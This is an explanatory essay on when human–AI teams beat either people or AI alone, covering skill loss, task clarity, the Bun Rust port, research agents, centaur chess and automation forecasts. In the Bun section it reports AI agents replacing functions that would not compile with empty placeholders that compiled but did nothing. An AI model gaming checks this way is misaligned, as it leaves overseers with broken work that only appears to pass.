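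Conversations with a chatbot can look like feedback without providing any. Stefan Herzog, who co-led the reanalysis, told Max Planck Neuroscience that chatbots could help people learn by giving them personalised explanations. But he said a chatbot's answers can be wrong, so people still need an independent way to find out what is correct. He also warned that people could lose skills by handing mental work to AI.

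### Do people lose skill?

The best-known evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopy, which doctors use to look for adenomas (growths in the bowel that can become cancerous). Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI tool to highlight possible growths. The tool was available on some days but not others, so the researchers could see how the doctors performed without it.

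In the three months before the clinics introduced the tool, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The comparison covers 1,443 procedures, so the six-point drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

But the study was observational and had no comparison clinics without the tool, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could have caused the drop. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may have kept their ability but searched less carefully without the tool because they had grown used to its prompts. That would still be a problem for patients, but it would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

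Colonoscopy also gives doctors incomplete feedback. A laboratory can confirm what a removed growth was, but nobody tells doctors about the growths they missed. Doctors could therefore gradually get worse at finding growths without noticing.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found a related problem in a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Pupils practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a GPT-4 tutor designed to give hints instead of answers, or with only their notes and textbooks. On the practice problems, pupils with the chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and pupils with the tutor scored 127% higher. On a later exam that nobody could use AI for, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than pupils who had practised without AI, while the tutor group scored about the same as them.

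Random assignment makes this experiment stronger evidence of cause than the colonoscopy study. However, the pupils failed to acquire a new skill, so the experiment doesn't show that experts lose skills they already have. The tutor's results also suggest that the harm depends on how people use AI, since a chatbot that supplies the answer lets pupils skip the work they would learn from. The pupils with the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, so they had no reason to change how they used it.

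A more recent school trial had a better outcome. Black Enterprise's *AI Tutors, With A Little Human Help, Offer ‘Reliable’ Instruction, Study Finds* (2026) describes an experiment by Eedi, an education company, with 165 British pupils aged 13 to 15. A language model drafted replies to pupils who needed help with mathematics, and human tutors could edit each reply before sending it. Pupils taught this way later solved 66.2% of new kinds of problems, compared with 60.7% for pupils taught by human tutors alone.

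The tutors approved about three-quarters of the drafts with few or no changes. The AI made factual errors in only 5 of 3,617 messages. The comparison had no group taught by the AI alone, so it shows that the AI augmented the tutors but can't show synergy. Eedi also has a commercial interest in the result. Still, the result is further evidence that AI can support learning when it is used to teach.

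A moderate loss of skill can substantially lower a team's accuracy. If the hypothetical doctor's accuracy fell from 70% to 60%, the either-right ceiling would drop only from 95.5% to 94%. But the team's accuracy would fall from 77% to 70% if the doctor took and rejected advice at the same rates as before. With the confirmation tree, where a second doctor settles disagreements, accuracy would fall from 85% to 77% if both doctors had declined. The software alone would still score 85%.

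A clinic can detect such a decline only if its doctors sometimes work without the AI and someone checks the results. The Polish clinics had records of unaided work because the tool was not always available. Where people use AI on every case, managers would have to assign some cases to be done without it to find out how well people still perform alone.

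## Does a clear starting point favour the team or the AI alone?

A clear starting point probably helps an AI working alone more than it helps a team, because someone has already decided what to make and how to check it, which a person in the team would otherwise have done. An AI working alone does worse when the starting point is unclear, but a team may do no better. In early 2025, AI slowed down developers who knew their code well, because much of the information it needed was known only to them.

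### Three parts of a clear start

A task has a clear starting point if it begins with a stated goal, the material needed to reach it, and a way to tell when the work is done. For example, a request to make every page of a website load within one second, with the website's code and a timing program attached, has all three, while a request to "make the website faster" has none.

If the goal is stated, the model doesn't have to guess what the person wants, and a wrong guess would spoil everything that follows. If the material is supplied, the model doesn't have to detect that something is missing and search for it. A test of completion identifies what has gone wrong so that the model can try again, though it removes no steps.

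Suppose a job involves 5 choices about the goal, 15 pieces of information to find, and 80 ordinary steps. The model gets each choice right 90% of the time, each piece of information 97%, and each ordinary step 99%. Any error ruins the result.

| What the model starts with | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| None of the three | 17% |
| The goal | 28% |
| The goal and the material | 45% |
| The goal, the material and a test that lets it fix nine in ten errors | 92% |

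The test makes the largest difference here because it cuts the error rate on all 80 remaining steps to a tenth of what it was. But it must test for the right thing. If the model had the same test for the 80 steps but still had to work out the goal and find the material, it would succeed only 35% of the time, and it would often do the wrong job and still pass the test.

### Two predictions

A clear starting point might help the team. The AI can contribute at once because the person doesn't have to spend long explaining the project, and both can check whether the work is going well. If so, the team's lead over the better of the two working alone should grow as tasks become clearer.

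The opposite prediction is that a clear starting point favours the AI working alone, because a person no longer needs to frame the task. The team's lead should then shrink as tasks become clearer.

In the hypothetical job, a person who supplies the goal and the material raises the chance of success from 17% to 45%. If a client had already written both down, the AI would reach 45% alone. Its score would then include human work that otherwise counts towards the team's, such as a month someone spent writing the specification.

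The best test would give clear and unclear versions of the same task to people alone, an AI alone and human–AI teams. Each of the main studies leaves out at least one of these groups.

### Untidy tasks

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's researchers measured how much messiness lowers an AI's success. They scored all their tasks except the very short ones, giving one point for each of 16 features that make real work harder than a benchmark. Some of these features are gaps in the starting point, such as partly hidden scoring rules, information the agent has to look for, or the lack of a ready way to check its answer. Others are hazards during the work, such as the possibility of irreversible mistakes.

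Among tasks that take people equally long, the success rate was about 8 percentage points lower for each extra point. An agent that solves 60% of tasks with a score of 2 would solve about 36% of equally long tasks with a score of 5. The researchers chose features they expected to be hard for AI, which may exaggerate the effect. The tasks were fairly tidy, averaging 3.2 points with none above 8, whereas METR estimates that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

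AI models succeeded less often on untidier tasks, but they improved just as quickly on them. On tasks that take people less than an hour, their success rate rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025, for both tidier and untidier tasks. A team that relies on its tasks being too untidy for AI may therefore lose its advantage as models improve.

Agents did not always use the material they had. In one task, they could read a guide to an unfamiliar programming interface, but they typically guessed at the commands and opened the guide only after an error. Two of the hardest tasks for their length gave agents no easy way to check their work. Both required the agent to work out a hidden mathematical function, and each attempt to get information about it used a lot of resources.

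A start that is clear to a person can also mislead a model. One task asked for a fact from "the AR report", which was stored somewhere in a set of folders. METR made a second version with meaningless file names and a prompt that did not name the report. In the second version, people took 53 minutes instead of 24, but OpenAI's o1 succeeded in 50% of attempts instead of 34%. In the original, o1 often searched for "AR report", found nothing because the file had a slightly different name, and guessed. METR ran only about a hundred attempts across the two versions, so the gap in success rates could be due to chance, but searching for the wrong name did cause some of the failures.

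These agents all worked without people, so the results support the claim that clarity helps an AI alone, but they can't show whether a team would have gained more or less from it.

### Code that its developers know well

METR also found that, on a small set of repairs to its own software, outside contractors new to the code took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The AI agents' success rates were in line with the contractors' times, not the staff's, so in this respect the agents were like skilled newcomers.

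In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when such a newcomer helps an expert. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed on each one. When it was, the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

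The developers took 19% longer to finish jobs when they were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

Each job had a stated goal, such as fixing a particular bug, but developers said the AI did not use important knowledge about the project that they had never written down. AI slowed them more on jobs they knew better. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. Becker and colleagues think these factors probably contributed to the slowdown, but call the evidence for any single cause speculative.

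The test for whether a task was finished was also incomplete. In preliminary trials on several of the same projects, agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got the main function right without human help but did not meet every requirement, typically because they left out documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules.

The trial shows that a person can know exactly what an AI lacks and still gain nothing from working with it, because passing on that knowledge and correcting the AI's work take time. The trial had no AI-only condition, so it can't show whether the AI alone would have done better. It also measured time, whereas most studies of synergy measure quality.

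The 19% figure is now out of date, and METR had trouble replacing it. In a follow-up, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for developers from the original trial and by 4% for new recruits. The confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group, and from 15% less to 9% more for the second, so both include no effect. *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026), a commentary on the follow-up, objects to posts that reported the 18% as an established gain.

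The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some jobs because they might have had to do them unaided. These were probably jobs where developers expected AI to help a lot. If many of them had a clear starting point, the experiment lost the cases that would best show how clarity affects a team. METR thinks AI probably helps developers more than it did in early 2025, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change, as quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*.

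### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun is a widely used tool for running and building JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in a language called Zig, and errors in how it managed memory caused crashes and leaks. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude translated all 535,496 lines into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many such errors. The work took 11 days in May 2026, with one engineer supervising up to 64 copies of the model at a time.

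This job had an exceptionally clear starting point. The old program defined what the new one had to do, and its code was the text to translate. Bun also had tests with more than a million checks, written in a language that worked with either version. Sumner spent about three hours discussing translation rules with Claude, had it write them down, and tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

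According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, writing the code took about two days. None of it worked at first. The agents worked through the compiler's list of about 16,000 errors, by Sumner's count, and then through the failing tests until every one passed.

Sumner spent most of his time reading the agents' output and changing their instructions when he saw a problem. For example, when he asked them to get the code to compile, they began replacing functions that wouldn't compile with empty placeholders, which compiled but did nothing. Sumner told the models that reviewed the code to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and a few hours later the agents had stopped doing this.

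The tests also missed some errors. People later found 19 faults that the translation had introduced, which Sumner says his team has fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so his account is not independent. However, Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside his installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which confirms that the new version of Bun is in everyday use.

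Sumner estimates that the port would have taken three engineers a year, or roughly 6,000 hours. If he worked 12 hours on each of the 11 days, he contributed about 130 hours, around 2% of that. Nobody ran the agents without him, so we don't know whether they would have finished. The estimate leaves out the work of the people who had been writing Bun and its tests since 2021, which made the starting point clear.

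### Two open research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a clear question but no reliable way to tell when they had answered it. The questions came from two unpublished research papers. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given unfamiliar kinds of data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each, with $3,000 of model use and access to specialised processors. The papers' original authors then graded its work as if reviewing it for a leading conference.

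The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faults on rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents were poor at judging what would count as an answer. In the persona project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. In the other project, the agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. The author who graded this paper called that inference "a huge leap".

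The agents could ask another copy of the model to review each draft, and it never recommended acceptance. Its reviews contained many of the criticisms that the human experts later made, but they listed fatal problems alongside minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

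A researcher who checked on the agent after five hours might have told it to keep exploring. Kirgis and colleagues didn't test this. The original authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, helped set the budgets, and graded the results. During the runs, people fixed a software bug, gave the agents an extra day, and asked them to rewrite their papers more clearly.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also spent months on their own approaches, which might have made them stricter. A second system, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways on one of the questions, so the problem was not limited to Opus, though stronger models have since appeared.

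Clarity may not be the only reason this result differs from the Bun port. Sumner also used a newer model, spent about $165,000 at list prices (55 times the budget for each research question), and watched the agents closely. The comparison is still useful because the agents managed the engineering in both cases. Sumner's agents could use tests to see when a piece of work was wrong and when it was finished, whereas the research agents had to judge this for themselves.

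Kirgis and colleagues also list experiments in which agents working towards a fixed score beat human experts, for example at speeding up the training of a small language model. These results support the prediction that clarity helps AI working alone, although the experiments did not test human–AI teams.

### How far can tests carry an AI?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in early 2026 that AI could already complete very large software jobs if the results were easy to check with few resources and the job needed no new ideas. He tentatively put the 50% time horizon for such jobs at between a month and several years of human work, roughly 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks and perhaps more.

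Greenblatt's explanation is that a model can write tests, work until they pass, and then write more. It will make bad decisions, but few will ruin the job because it keeps finding and fixing the consequences. In his own trials, agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each of two software projects after he had spent an hour or two writing guidance, though the code was of low quality. On a third project, which asked for improvements to an AI method that people had already tuned well, the agents made only a few days' to a little over a week's worth of progress. They were not good at finding ideas or deciding which to pursue. Greenblatt did not identify the projects, so outsiders can't check his estimates.

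One critic replied that such jobs are long only in total, because a large group of people who each knew little about the project could also do them. Each person would pick a failing test, look at how the original program behaves, and fix that one thing. Measured by the longest piece of work one worker must be able to handle, the horizon may be only a few days or a week. Greenblatt agreed that this was reasonably likely, but said an AI with such a week-long horizon could still speed up AI research a great deal.

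The Bun port fits the critic's description well. The agents translated Bun file by file and could fix most errors without understanding the whole program. The critic also expected many mistakes in anything the tests did not cover. The port has nineteen known faults in half a million lines, which is better than the critic expected, though users may find more.

This disagreement matters for teams because some jobs have good tests but don't divide easily. In software that runs on many machines, for example, a change to one part can disrupt the others. If AI succeeds mainly because a job divides into small pieces, a person who understands the whole design should still be valuable on jobs like these. Even on jobs that do divide, Greenblatt expects about 15 minutes of human advice a day to help a lot. He says agents lose sight of the larger aim in ways that are often obvious to someone who hardly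 knows the project.

### Which kinds of task favour a team?

The evidence is thinnest for tasks without a clear starting point. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out that current benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and neglect other parts of research, such as coming up with ideas and deciding which to pursue. They propose randomised trials that compare people with AI. To test for synergy, such trials would also need a group in which people and AI work together.

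The evidence doesn't clearly support either prediction. Among tasks with a clear starting point, a team came out ahead in the inventory game, where players saw results after each round, but the AI alone usually came out ahead on questions where people got no feedback. For tasks with an unclear starting point, we can't tell which does better because of the missing scores. In the table, "team ahead" means synergy.

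| Starting point | Feedback | Type of task | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Fast | Ordering stock in a simulated shop | Team ahead |
| Clear | Fast | Software work with automatic tests | Unknown. Agents alone have beaten experts on some jobs, and human help added 7 to 10 points in one small study |
| Clear | Slow or none | Multiple-choice questions, chest X-rays | AI alone ahead in most comparisons |
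| Unclear | Fast | Travel plans for someone with unstated wishes | Unknown. Users preferred the team's plans to the AI's, but nobody planned without AI |
| Unclear | Fast | Changes to code with unwritten rules | Unknown. AI slowed experts in early 2025, and there is no AI-only score |
| Unclear | Slow | Open research questions | Unknown. AI alone fell short of publishable work, and there is no team score |

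## What happened to human–computer teams in chess?

Teams of people and chess programs probably played better than the programs alone for a few years in the 2000s. By 2014 their lead was small at best, and no recent results show that a person adds anything to the strongest programs. Chess is the only field in which we can follow a team's advantage from start to finish, but there is less evidence than the story's fame suggests.

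### Advanced Chess

Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997. As he recalled in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), he wondered what would happen if people and machines played as partners instead. He tried this idea, which he called Advanced Chess, in León, Spain, in 1998. Each player had a PC running the *engine* of his choice, a program that searches through possible moves and scores the resulting positions in fractions of a pawn.

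Kasparov's opponent was the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten him 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess, but with computers they drew 3–3. Kasparov said the engines prevented tactical blunders by either player, so his advantage in calculation no longer helped him. The match suggests that computer help can narrow the gap between two people, but it can't show synergy because no engine played alone.

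### Two amateurs and three computers

Freestyle chess went further and let participants use any software, any number of computers, and help from other people. The PAL Group, a company in Abu Dhabi, sponsored eight online freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008. Players called a human–engine team a "centaur".

Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first tournament. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), some of their opponents were grandmasters rated about 1,000 points above them. Chess uses the Elo scale, on which a player rated d points below an opponent can expect to score

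1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

points per game. At a difference of 1,000 points, that is about one point in 300 games. With computers on both sides, the amateurs won the final 2.5–1.5 against a grandmaster who was working with another strong player.

The pair described their methods in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They picked about three candidate moves, based on either their own experience or agreement among several engines. Each man then explored different lines, and together they compared the engines' evaluations of the best ones. They also knew how each engine tended to misjudge certain positions.

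The team did much of its work before the games. Stephen had already tried out the opening of the final's one decisive game in hundreds of games on the chess server, and his preparation lasted until move 17. At move 23 the team rejected the move that nearly every engine preferred, because another move would force its opponent to misplace his queen.

These skills differ from ordinary chess skill. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) cites a study by Krakowski, Luger and Raisch that found no relationship between players' results in human tournaments and the same players' results in freestyle ones. Strong players may have trusted their own judgment too readily, or had less practice with the software.

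Choosing between engines could decide a game. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) describes a player who spent three and a half minutes on a move and missed a win because several of his engines rated the winning move as a draw. In later tests on an ordinary four-core computer, the engine Stockfish took three minutes to find the move, while Houdini still rated the position as almost level after 80 minutes. The player's opponent saw the danger during the game because he was running a third engine, Komodo.

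### Did teams beat engines alone?

Results from the PAL/CSS Freestyle tournaments were less clear than Arno Nickel's claim, in ChessBase's *Eighth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament with $16,000 prize fund* (2008), that teams had proved "considerably stronger" than engines alone. Nickel, a correspondence chess grandmaster, represented the sponsor. In the second tournament, in 2006, four of the eight finalists were engines playing alone. The winner was the sponsor's owner, who had the special-purpose chess computer Hydra. An unassisted engine, Rybka, came third, as Nickel reported in *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*. The organisers then planned a slower time limit so that people could contribute more.

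In 2007, a 32-processor machine playing alone came first among 112 entrants in the main stage of the sixth tournament, but finished sixth of ten in the final, which a human-led team won. The organisers banned automatic play from the seventh tournament on, so results from the last two tournaments don't show how teams compared with engines playing alone.

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, compared the quality of the moves instead of the results. A tournament has few games but thousands of moves, so this gives a much larger sample. Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, explains the method. A strong engine scores the reasonable moves in each position. A statistical model then estimates how well the player tells good moves from slightly worse ones, and how often the player avoids bad ones. From this the model predicts the player's average error on a fixed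 set of positions, and converts it to a rating:

rating = 3571 − 15,413 × average error.

The error is in pawns, scaled so that a given loss counts for less when one side is already well ahead.

*Human and Computer Preferences at Chess* (Regan, Biswas and Zhou, 2014) applied the method to 129 games from three freestyle finals and 84 games between seven of the strongest engines of the time. It also rated games from a 2013 engine championship. The brackets give 95% intervals.

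| Games | Rating, whole game | Rating, first 60 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Freestyle finals, 2007–08 | 3106 (3078–3133) | 3112 (3084–3141) |
| Engines alone, 2007–08 | 2985 (2954–3016) | 3056 (3023–3088) |
| Engines alone, 2013 | 3083 (3062–3105) | 3096 (3072–3120) |

Over whole games, the teams led the engines of their day by 121 rating points, which by the formula above means their average error was about a fifth smaller. But the engines often played well past move 60, where their measured quality was lower, and the teams rarely did. Over the first 60 moves, the teams led by 56 points, which predicts a score of 58% in a direct match. A gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in a hundred.

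### Unequal hardware

The engines in this comparison had more time than freestyle teams but less computing power. Each engine had two hours for its first 40 moves and ran on a single processor core. A team under the usual freestyle rules had about 70 minutes for the same number of moves. According to Nickel, four-core machines were a high standard in freestyle chess at the time, and most teams used more than one computer. A team with two such machines had roughly five times as much computation available as an engine, although engines don't use extra cores with full efficiency.

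Some of the 56 points therefore probably came from hardware, but the study can't show how many. The 32-processor machine's sixth place suggests that hardware alone wasn't enough to win, but each finalist played only nine games.

Another analysis by Regan gave a mixed result. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* covers all eight tournaments, including the weaker entrants. It uses a different engine to evaluate moves because many teams had played with earlier versions of Rybka, the engine used in the first analysis. Regan ranked 850 performances by freestyle entrants alongside 849 by engines from the same years. Freestyle entrants took 85 of the top 100 places for how often they chose the move the evaluating engine rated best, but they did slightly worse than the engines on average error.

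The first of these measures makes the teams look stronger than they were. Regan and colleagues found that people steered games towards positions with only one good move, even when engines were advising them. They calculated that a player rated 3050 would pick the engine's first choice 65% of the time in positions from the freestyle finals, but 59.5% of the time in positions from the engines' games. The error measure is biased the other way, because the engines that did best on it had played at slower time limits than the teams. The best teams probably beat engines running on ordinary hardware, but the typical team may not have.

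### When did the lead disappear?

Regan and colleagues concluded that the teams' advantage had disappeared by 2013, because engines alone then played about as well as the teams of 2007–08. The comparison is unequal because a team in 2013 would also have had 2013 engines.

The Freestyle Battle, a 2014 tournament, provides a better test. Its 30 participants could play each round as a team or leave an engine to play alone. After 18 of 29 rounds, teams led engines by 53.5 to 42.5 in the 96 games between them. The teams had White, which moves first, in 54 of those games. They scored 65% with White and 44% with Black, or about 54% counting both colours equally. With so few games, a lead of that size could be due to chance.

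Nickel inferred from the difference between the teams' results with White and with Black that their advantage lay mainly in the opening, and almost vanished if they gained nothing there. Hardware mattered too. Two participants ran a private engine on machines with far more cores than most teams had. That engine won 4, lost 4 and drew 22 of its 30 games against teams, while the teams scored 58% against all the other engines.

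A team won the tournament, but 25 of the 30 participants played always or mainly as teams, so a team was likely to win even if the people added nothing. In a preliminary analysis of the games, Regan and colleagues found no overall improvement in move quality over engines alone.

Nickel also listed the disadvantages of having a person on the team. People lose time operating the software and sometimes make mistakes with it. They interrupt the engine's search, while an engine left alone keeps calculating during the opponent's turn. As engines made fewer errors for people to correct, these disadvantages would have mattered more.

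There is no agreed date for the end of the era. The pseudonymous writer Gwern said in 2018 that it had lasted "barely a decade", which would put the end by 2008 if it began at León, or by about 2015 if it began with the first freestyle tournament. The economist Tyler Cowen, who had popularised freestyle chess as a model for work, wrote in 2024 that engines had been too strong for human–computer teams "for years", but neither he nor Gwern gave a measurement.

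Few tournaments could have settled whether people still add anything to the best engines. Ozymandias (2019), writing on a forum for centaur players, counted only three sponsored events worth mentioning in the previous decade, in 2010, 2014 and 2017. The claim that people now add nothing is plausible, but it rests more on the engines' strength than on a direct test.

### Correspondence chess

Correspondence players are also allowed to use engines, and they have far more time per game than freestyle players. If human judgment still helped, their games should be a good place to see it. In the 34th correspondence world championship final, which began in December 2024, players had finished 54% of the games by August 2026, and all of those games were draws (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*).

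The remaining games could still produce a winner, since players often agree to quick draws and keep playing when one side has winning chances. But the results so far show that even the best correspondence players can rarely find an advantage that an opponent with similar engines can't neutralise. These results don't show what would happen if one side let its engine play alone.

The draws may also reflect the nature of chess as much as the people playing it. If good play from the normal starting position always leads to a draw, a player who already makes almost no mistakes has nothing left to gain from a partner. Engines can still outplay one another from less balanced positions. In the final of an engine championship where the organisers chose the openings, only 47% of games were draws, according to *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025). A contributor to Uski's forum thread, *ICCF tries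 to value draws*, says the correspondence federation has begun a trial tournament with openings of this kind. If some players consistently did better there than others with access to the same engines, that would be evidence that people still contribute.

Programs have taken over the job of choosing between engines. In Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers*, Cowen argues that the person's main role had been to decide which program to follow when two disagreed. He cites work at Google DeepMind, where researchers combined up to ten versions of the chess program AlphaZero, each trained to play in a different style. When one approach got stuck, the system switched to another. The combination played better than AlphaZero alone. Having different approaches still helped, but a person was no longer needed to supply them or choose between them.

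### A simulated team

Shoresh and Loewenstein tested how much a team could gain just by choosing between two players' moves. The players were Maia, a network that learned from human games and plays like a strong amateur, and Leela, which learned only by playing against itself. Both chose moves without searching ahead. The team played any move they agreed on, and a "manager" picked one of the two moves when they disagreed.

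In the first experiment, Maia and Leela were about equally strong, and neither was superhuman. Each team played 1,000 games against Stockfish on a weak setting, scoring 1 point for a win and 0.5 for a draw.

| Who chose the moves | Average score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.352 |
| Maia alone | 0.400 |
| Stockfish as manager, shallow search | 0.478 |
| Stockfish as manager, best result | 0.501 |
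| Manager trained on game results | 0.544 |
| Oracle | 0.799 |

The trained manager saw only the board, not the two suggested moves. It learned from thousands of disagreements. The researchers played out each one both ways to see which move led to the better result. The trained manager did better than a manager with expert knowledge of chess, perhaps because the expert judged each move as if an expert would also play the rest of the game.

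The oracle was a program that could simulate the opponent's replies before choosing. It plays the same role here as the either-right ceiling does for single questions. The trained manager achieved 36% of the oracle's gain over Maia. Part of the oracle's score comes from knowing what the opponent will do, so the most a real manager could gain may be much smaller than the oracle's gain.

The researchers then paired Maia with three stronger versions of Leela. Both kinds of manager still beat Leela alone with the weakest of the three, but not with the other two, although the oracle still gained a good deal. Maia's better moves mattered in only a few positions, and the managers couldn't identify those positions. A much weaker partner can therefore have something to add even when no one can tell when to follow it.

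In practice, anyone with access to the expert manager would do better to let it play alone. At its deepest setting, Stockfish would have scored 0.942 by playing the games itself, almost twice what the team scored under its direction. The trained manager avoids this problem because it couldn't play chess, but real teams rarely get to replay thousands of decisions to compare both choices. The study also used a network in place of people, who can investigate a position and discuss it as well as choose between two moves.

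### Is chess a precedent?

avturchin (2018), in *Gwern about centaurs*, quotes Gwern's argument that it was irresponsible to present centaurs as a reassuring model for the future of work. Engines were always going to keep improving, so the human partner would sooner or later become a "net liability". Gwern thinks this would have happened faster if serious research on computer chess had not largely stopped after Deep Blue. In the board game Go, he says, the period in which a person could help lasted a year at best. The post's title goes further than the argument it quotes, and claims that no useful human–machine combination will last more than ten years.

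One commenter objected that chess is a poor guide to most human activity because it has a limited set of moves and no hidden information. Gwern replied that, in that case, Cowen and Kasparov should not have generalised from chess when they liked its lesson. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't answer the objection that chess differs from most human activity.

The objection is strongest where the person has information that the AI lacks. Both members of a chess team see the whole board, so a person can contribute only skill, and an engine can acquire that skill by playing against itself. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment had patients' clinical histories, which the AI could not have learned from more training on X-rays. They would lose that advantage if the AI were given the histories too.

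Chess is a closer precedent for teams in which the person contributes judgment instead of information. Kasparov expected computers to handle tactics and leave strategy to people, and this division of labour worked until engines became good enough at strategy as well. The same is likely to happen sooner in fields where, as in chess, an AI gets fast feedback and can practise easily.

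## How long can a team's advantage last as AI improves?

A person who only corrects an AI's mistakes becomes less useful as the AI makes fewer of them, but someone who has information the AI lacks, or who can act where it can't, may stay useful for much longer. How much longer is uncertain, and forecasters differ by decades on when AI could do without people altogether.

### Fewer mistakes to correct

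We can use the break-even rule for overriding an AI to estimate how long a reviewer stays useful. Suppose an AI gets 20% of its answers wrong today and its error rate halves every year. A reviewer fixes a share c of its errors and spoils a share w of its correct answers. The team beats the AI until the AI's error rate falls to

w / (c + w).

The table shows when this happens for a reviewer who fixes half of the errors.

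| Correct answers spoiled | AI error rate at which the advantage ends | Years until then |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.1% | 1.1 |
| 1% | 2.0% | 3.4 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 6.6 |

A reviewer who wrongly changes half as many correct answers stays useful for about one more year, because that is how long the AI takes to halve its errors again. The advantage ends sooner if the remaining errors are harder to spot. For example, a reviewer who wrongly changes 1% of correct answers but catches only 10% of errors stops helping after about one year instead of three.

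The yearly halving is only an assumption, and AI doesn't improve at the same rate on every task. The calculation also leaves out everything a person might contribute besides corrections.

### The cyborg period

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit and others have argued that a field can pass through three stages as AI improves. In the human period, people clearly outperform AI. In the cyborg period, people and AI are comparable but have different strengths, so teams outperform either alone. In the AI period, people contribute nothing or make the result worse. Chess has reached the AI period, and proposed examples of the cyborg period include programming, trading and visual art.

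Fields can reach these stages at different times. Some may never enter an AI period, and others may have a very short cyborg period or skip it.

Teams won't necessarily outperform both members once the two are comparable and have different strengths. In Campagner and colleagues' knee study, for example, the radiologists and the AI were close in accuracy and often made different mistakes, but the team did worse than the AI. If people can't tell when to overrule the AI, it could therefore overtake humans in a field without teams ever outperforming both.

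The argument is also hard to prove wrong, since it allows the middle period to be long, short or absent. It is more useful for describing a field than for predicting how long a team's advantage will last.

### What if all the people left?

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, defined three more exact milestones in a 2026 essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence. She asked what would happen to a whole sector, such as farming or AI research, if either the people or the machines disappeared.

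- *Adequacy* is the point where machines could keep the sector going without people, however slowly.
- *Parity* is the point where removing the AI would slow the sector more than removing the people.
- *Supremacy* is the point where removing the people would make the sector more productive.

Farming has not reached adequacy, because without people tractors would stand idle and output would fall to zero. Cotra thinks yields would probably fall by well over 90% without machines. The two losses can add up to more than 100% because people and machines depend on each other.

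AI reaches adequacy in a sector when it can produce some output without people, parity when it produces more alone than people do alone, and supremacy when it produces more alone than people and AI do together. A team shows synergy while it produces more than either people or AI alone, so its advantage can last beyond adequacy and parity. For example, if a sector's output is 100 with both, 40 with people alone and 60 with AI alone, the sector is past parity, but the team still produces two-thirds more than AI alone.

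Even "full automation" would not necessarily end the advantage. Cotra earlier used that term for the point where an AI company could lose all its technical staff and slow down by less than 25%. If losing them slowed progress by 20%, the company would still be 25% faster with its staff than without them.

Supremacy also depends on cost. Cotra notes that a person paired with a chess engine can still draw against another engine by accepting every move their own engine suggests. But the person adds nothing, and anyone who wanted the most wins per dollar would use the engine alone.

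### Cotra's dates

Cotra applies the milestones to AI research and to AI production, which covers everything needed to make and run AI, from mines and chip factories to power plants. She thought AI research was close to adequacy and would probably reach it within a couple of years. Her median forecast for parity is early 2030, with supremacy within another year. For AI production, her median forecast for parity is mid-2032.

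Ryan Greenblatt quotes both medians in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). His own medians are early 2031 for research and late 2034 for production. His production milestone also includes the ability to win wars, which may explain part of the difference.

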